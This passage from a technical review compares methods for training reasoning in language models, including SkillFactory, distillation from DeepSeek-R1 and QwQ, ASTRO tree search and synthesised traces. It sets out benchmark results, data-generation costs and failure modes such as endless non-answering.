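Fine-tuning on this data also lowered the 1.5B model's GSM8K score from 59.2% to 23.4%. RL then raised it to 69.7%, slightly above the score from RL alone. A broad set of 220,000 traces might not have caused such a drop. The row shows how one small-scale imitation of BOLT performs on Countdown, so it is weak evidence about the original.

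No experiment of this kind includes ASTRO. The comparison also leaves out traces from a solver program, Claude's priming examples and selected web text, although Sprague and colleagues discuss ASTRO and the work of Gandhi and colleagues as related approaches.

### Distillation on the larger models

With the two 7B models, Sprague and colleagues compared SkillFactory only with distillation and RL alone. The scores below are all after RL.

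| Starting model | Harder Countdown, distillation | Harder Countdown, SkillFactory | Ten other tests, distillation | Ten other tests, SkillFactory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 21.2% | 25.1% | 32.6% | 31.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.4% | 37.0% | 70.1% | 54.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B (instruction-tuned) | 59.6% | 65.3% | 80.0% | 77.3% |

For every model, SkillFactory scores higher on Countdown and distillation scores higher on the other tests, though SkillFactory's lead on Countdown is less than a point for the 7B Qwen. Sprague and colleagues write in their review of earlier methods that distillation often struggles to generalise beyond the subjects of its traces, but their own results are evidence against this.

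Word puzzles and multiplication of four- and five-digit numbers account for over 90% of distillation's 16-point lead over SkillFactory with the 7B Qwen. On four-digit multiplication, distillation scored 61.9% and SkillFactory 26.9%. Sprague and colleagues suggest that R1's traces carry broad knowledge and varied ways of reasoning. The varied reasoning is the more likely cause, since the traces come from solving Countdown puzzles and teach little about English spelling. Yet the model's score on forming four-letter words from initials rose from 50.4% to 62.8% after SFT alone, before any RL.

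The amount of data also matters. On the OpenThoughts mathematics and science questions, Sprague and colleagues distilled from QwQ and then ran the same RL. Distillation averaged 33.5% on the four tests with 1,000 traces, below RL alone at 38.0%, and 42.5% with 10,000. SkillFactory reached about the same level with a tenth of the data, averaging 42.1% with 1,000 traces, but dropped to 40.6% with 10,000. A training limit of 4,096 tokens may have held distillation back, because QwQ's traces are often long.

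### What the data cost to generate

A full tree search in ASTRO takes up to 8 × 16 × 32 = 4,096 rollouts per problem. SkillFactory uses 64 attempts and 64 × 4 = 256 checks per Countdown puzzle, for a total of 320 texts.

| Data | Writer | Texts per question | Questions | Total texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASTRO | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | up to 4,096 | 20,721 | up to 84.9 million |
| SkillFactory, Countdown | The trained model, 1.5B or 7B | 320 | 4,000 | 1.28 million |
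| SkillFactory, OpenThoughts | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 32 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| Priming, one mixture | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

ASTRO needs up to 13 times as many texts per question as SkillFactory does on Countdown. The model that generates them also has about 47 times as many parameters as the smallest SkillFactory model, so if the texts were equally long and compute rose in proportion to model size, one ASTRO problem would take up to 600 times as much compute. This is a rough upper estimate, because a rollout starts from a partial solution and is shorter than a full attempt, and using a 70B model is a separate choice from using tree search. However, the count leaves out ASTRO's proposed steps, its eight quality checks per solution and the rewriting into prose.

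ASTRO's finished traces have at most three endings each, so they use very little of this search. The maximum number of rollouts, divided by the 36,100 training examples, is about 2,350 per example.

For OpenThoughts, Sprague and colleagues cut the compute per question to a tenth, with 16 attempts and one check for each. This was possible partly because some of the prompts gave the model the answer. Training on the 32,000 texts from the 1,000-question version led to almost the same average after RL as training on 10,000 traces from QwQ.

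Distillation needs the fewest texts, since one good trace per question is enough. The main expense is training the teacher model, which someone else has usually already paid for.

### What a filter for correct answers adds

Most of the methods in the first table also depend on known answers. Yu and colleagues measured how much filtering out wrong answers contributes to distillation. Qwen3-4B, without its thinking mode, answered 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each. It produced 22,222 right traces and 25,778 wrong ones, so the usual filter would have discarded more than half.

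Yu and colleagues fine-tuned several models on either the correct or the incorrect traces. On mathematics tests, the incorrect traces produced 94.7% of the gain that the correct ones did. On tests of general knowledge, science and coding, the difference averaged about one point.

Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems before fine-tuning, 36.4% after fine-tuning on right traces and 34.6% after fine-tuning on wrong ones. The models therefore did not simply memorise the wrong answers.

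Incorrect traces helped most when correct ones were scarce. With 512 correct traces, adding five incorrect ones for each raised Qwen3-1.7B-Base's average score on five mathematics tests from 20.4% to 26.4%. The number of different problems mattered little. Training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each worked about as well as training on 16,000 problems with four attempts each.

The wrong set probably leans towards harder problems than the right set, because hard problems yield more wrong traces. This could offset some of the damage from the errors. Yu and colleagues also tested the models only after SFT, so the effect on later RL is unknown.

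Their result does not mean that SkillFactory could drop its answer key, which determines which checks are kept and which attempt comes last. When Sprague and colleagues removed the ordering rules, the model did much worse. A SkillFactory trace that ends in a wrong answer shows the model checking its work and still stopping at that answer, whereas a wrong answer at the end of an ordinary trace is one bad line.

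### Synthesised traces against distilled traces

*An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of preparing Qwen2.5-7B for RL. One used about 5,000 synthesised traces for hard problems, built to contain patterns such as reflection and verification. The other used about 50,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1, selected for suitable length and accuracy. The table shows the effect of SFT, before any RL.

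| Training data | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Omni-MATH | LiveAoPS | Average length on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.0% | 3.3% | 19.0% | 17.3% | 630 tokens |
| 5,000 synthesised traces | 19.7% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 10.2% | 1,151 tokens |
| 50,000 distilled traces | 82.9% | 33.3% | 38.4% | 49.5% | 5,078 tokens |

The synthesised traces made the answers longer and mostly worse. The gain on AIME is one problem out of 30. Chen and colleagues explain that simple recipes for synthesising traces can't capture the complex procedures a strong reasoning model uses.

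The distilled set is ten times as large, so the table doesn't show how much of the gap comes from quality. In Yang, Tong and colleagues' comparison, with about 200,000 traces of each kind, distilled traces led by only six points on MATH-500. They trained a different model, but a good part of the 63-point gap here probably comes from the amount of data.

RL narrowed the difference. The model that started from synthesised traces improved steadily and wrote longer answers, but it needed more steps than the distilled model to reach similar results. The distilled model's answers sometimes became shorter. With plenty of compute for RL, distilled traces would mainly provide a head start, but in a short run, like the 150 steps in SkillFactory, that head start could determine which model does better.

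### Where distillation fails

Yin and colleagues found that small models trained on long traces often copy the form of the reasoning without its logic, which they call "formalistic long-time thinking". In one of their examples, a model must tell people that it studies computer science without using the words "computer" or "science". The model proposes a description, writes "Alternatively" or "Wait", proposes another, and never gives an answer.

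Four models were fine-tuned on Sky-T1, a public dataset distilled from QwQ, and on tree-search data generated for the study. The instruction-following test consists of conversations in which the model must obey several requests.

| Model | MATH-500: before | Sky-T1 | Tree search | English instructions: before | Sky-T1 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 47.0% | 44.0% | 51.4% | 76.2% | 31.6% | 76.6% |
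| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.0% | 61.6% | 64.0% | 72.8% | 24.5% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 38.4% | 34.4% | 46.8% | 43.8% | 11.8% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 33.0% | 19.0% | 38.6% | 47.8% | 10.0% | 50.6% |

The distilled data lowered every score in the table, with much larger drops on instructions than on mathematics. The tree-search data raised every score. The tree-search data still depend on stronger models, since two models with 70 billion or more parameters wrote them, but the results show that traces from ordinary models can train a small student better than traces from a reasoning model.

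These results seem to contradict those of Chen and colleagues, whose Qwen2.5-7B gained 36 points on MATH-500 from distillation. The teachers and the amount of data were different, and token limits could matter as well. Chen and colleagues' distilled model wrote about 15,500 tokens per answer on AIME, and a test with a tighter limit would have cut off many of those answers.

Yin and colleagues present strong evidence that these models keep generating text without answering. The claim that the models miss the logic is an interpretation, because a model could follow the reasoning and still fail to stop.

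Training on tree-search data can also cause the problem. After SFT on these data, Llama-3.1-8B left 1.7% of the English instruction prompts without an answer. DPO on pairs of right and wrong paths raised this to 90.9%. Yin and colleagues reduced it to 1.9% by choosing paths of different lengths, softening the DPO loss and adding the SFT loss to it.

Chen and colleagues saw a related failure when their RL reward included a bonus for long answers. The answers got longer, but more of them hit the length limit before finishing, and accuracy fell. A capped bonus for words such as "wait" and "verify" did not have this effect. They conclude that longer answers result from better reasoning and do not cause it.

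*Deconstructing Long Chain-of-Thought* (Luo, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that traces from QwQ, a Qwen-family model, worked much better on Qwen models than on Llama models. After training on 6,000 QwQ traces, Qwen2.5-32B scored 91.9% on MATH-500, slightly above its teacher, while Llama-3.1-8B scored 47.9%. Size alone doesn't explain which students fail, since even Llama-3.1-70B, with more than twice as many parameters as the teacher, fell from 68.0% to 65.3% after training on QwQ traces.

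Traces from DeepSeek-R1 transferred better, bringing Llama-3.1-8B to 53.3%. But in Yang, Tong and colleagues' experiment, the same Llama model scored above 70% after training on traces from QwQ, so the mismatch between families can't be the whole explanation. Llama may need more than 6,000 examples.

Luo and colleagues also found that repetition is part of the problem. They had a language model split each trace into separate approaches and group the similar ones, then removed the repeats and lightly rewrote the rest to read smoothly. Trained on the shortened traces, Llama-3.1-70B scored 69.7% on MATH-500, and its average answer shrank from about 12,700 tokens to 2,900. When they also removed the wrong approaches, scores fell slightly, with larger drops on harder tests.
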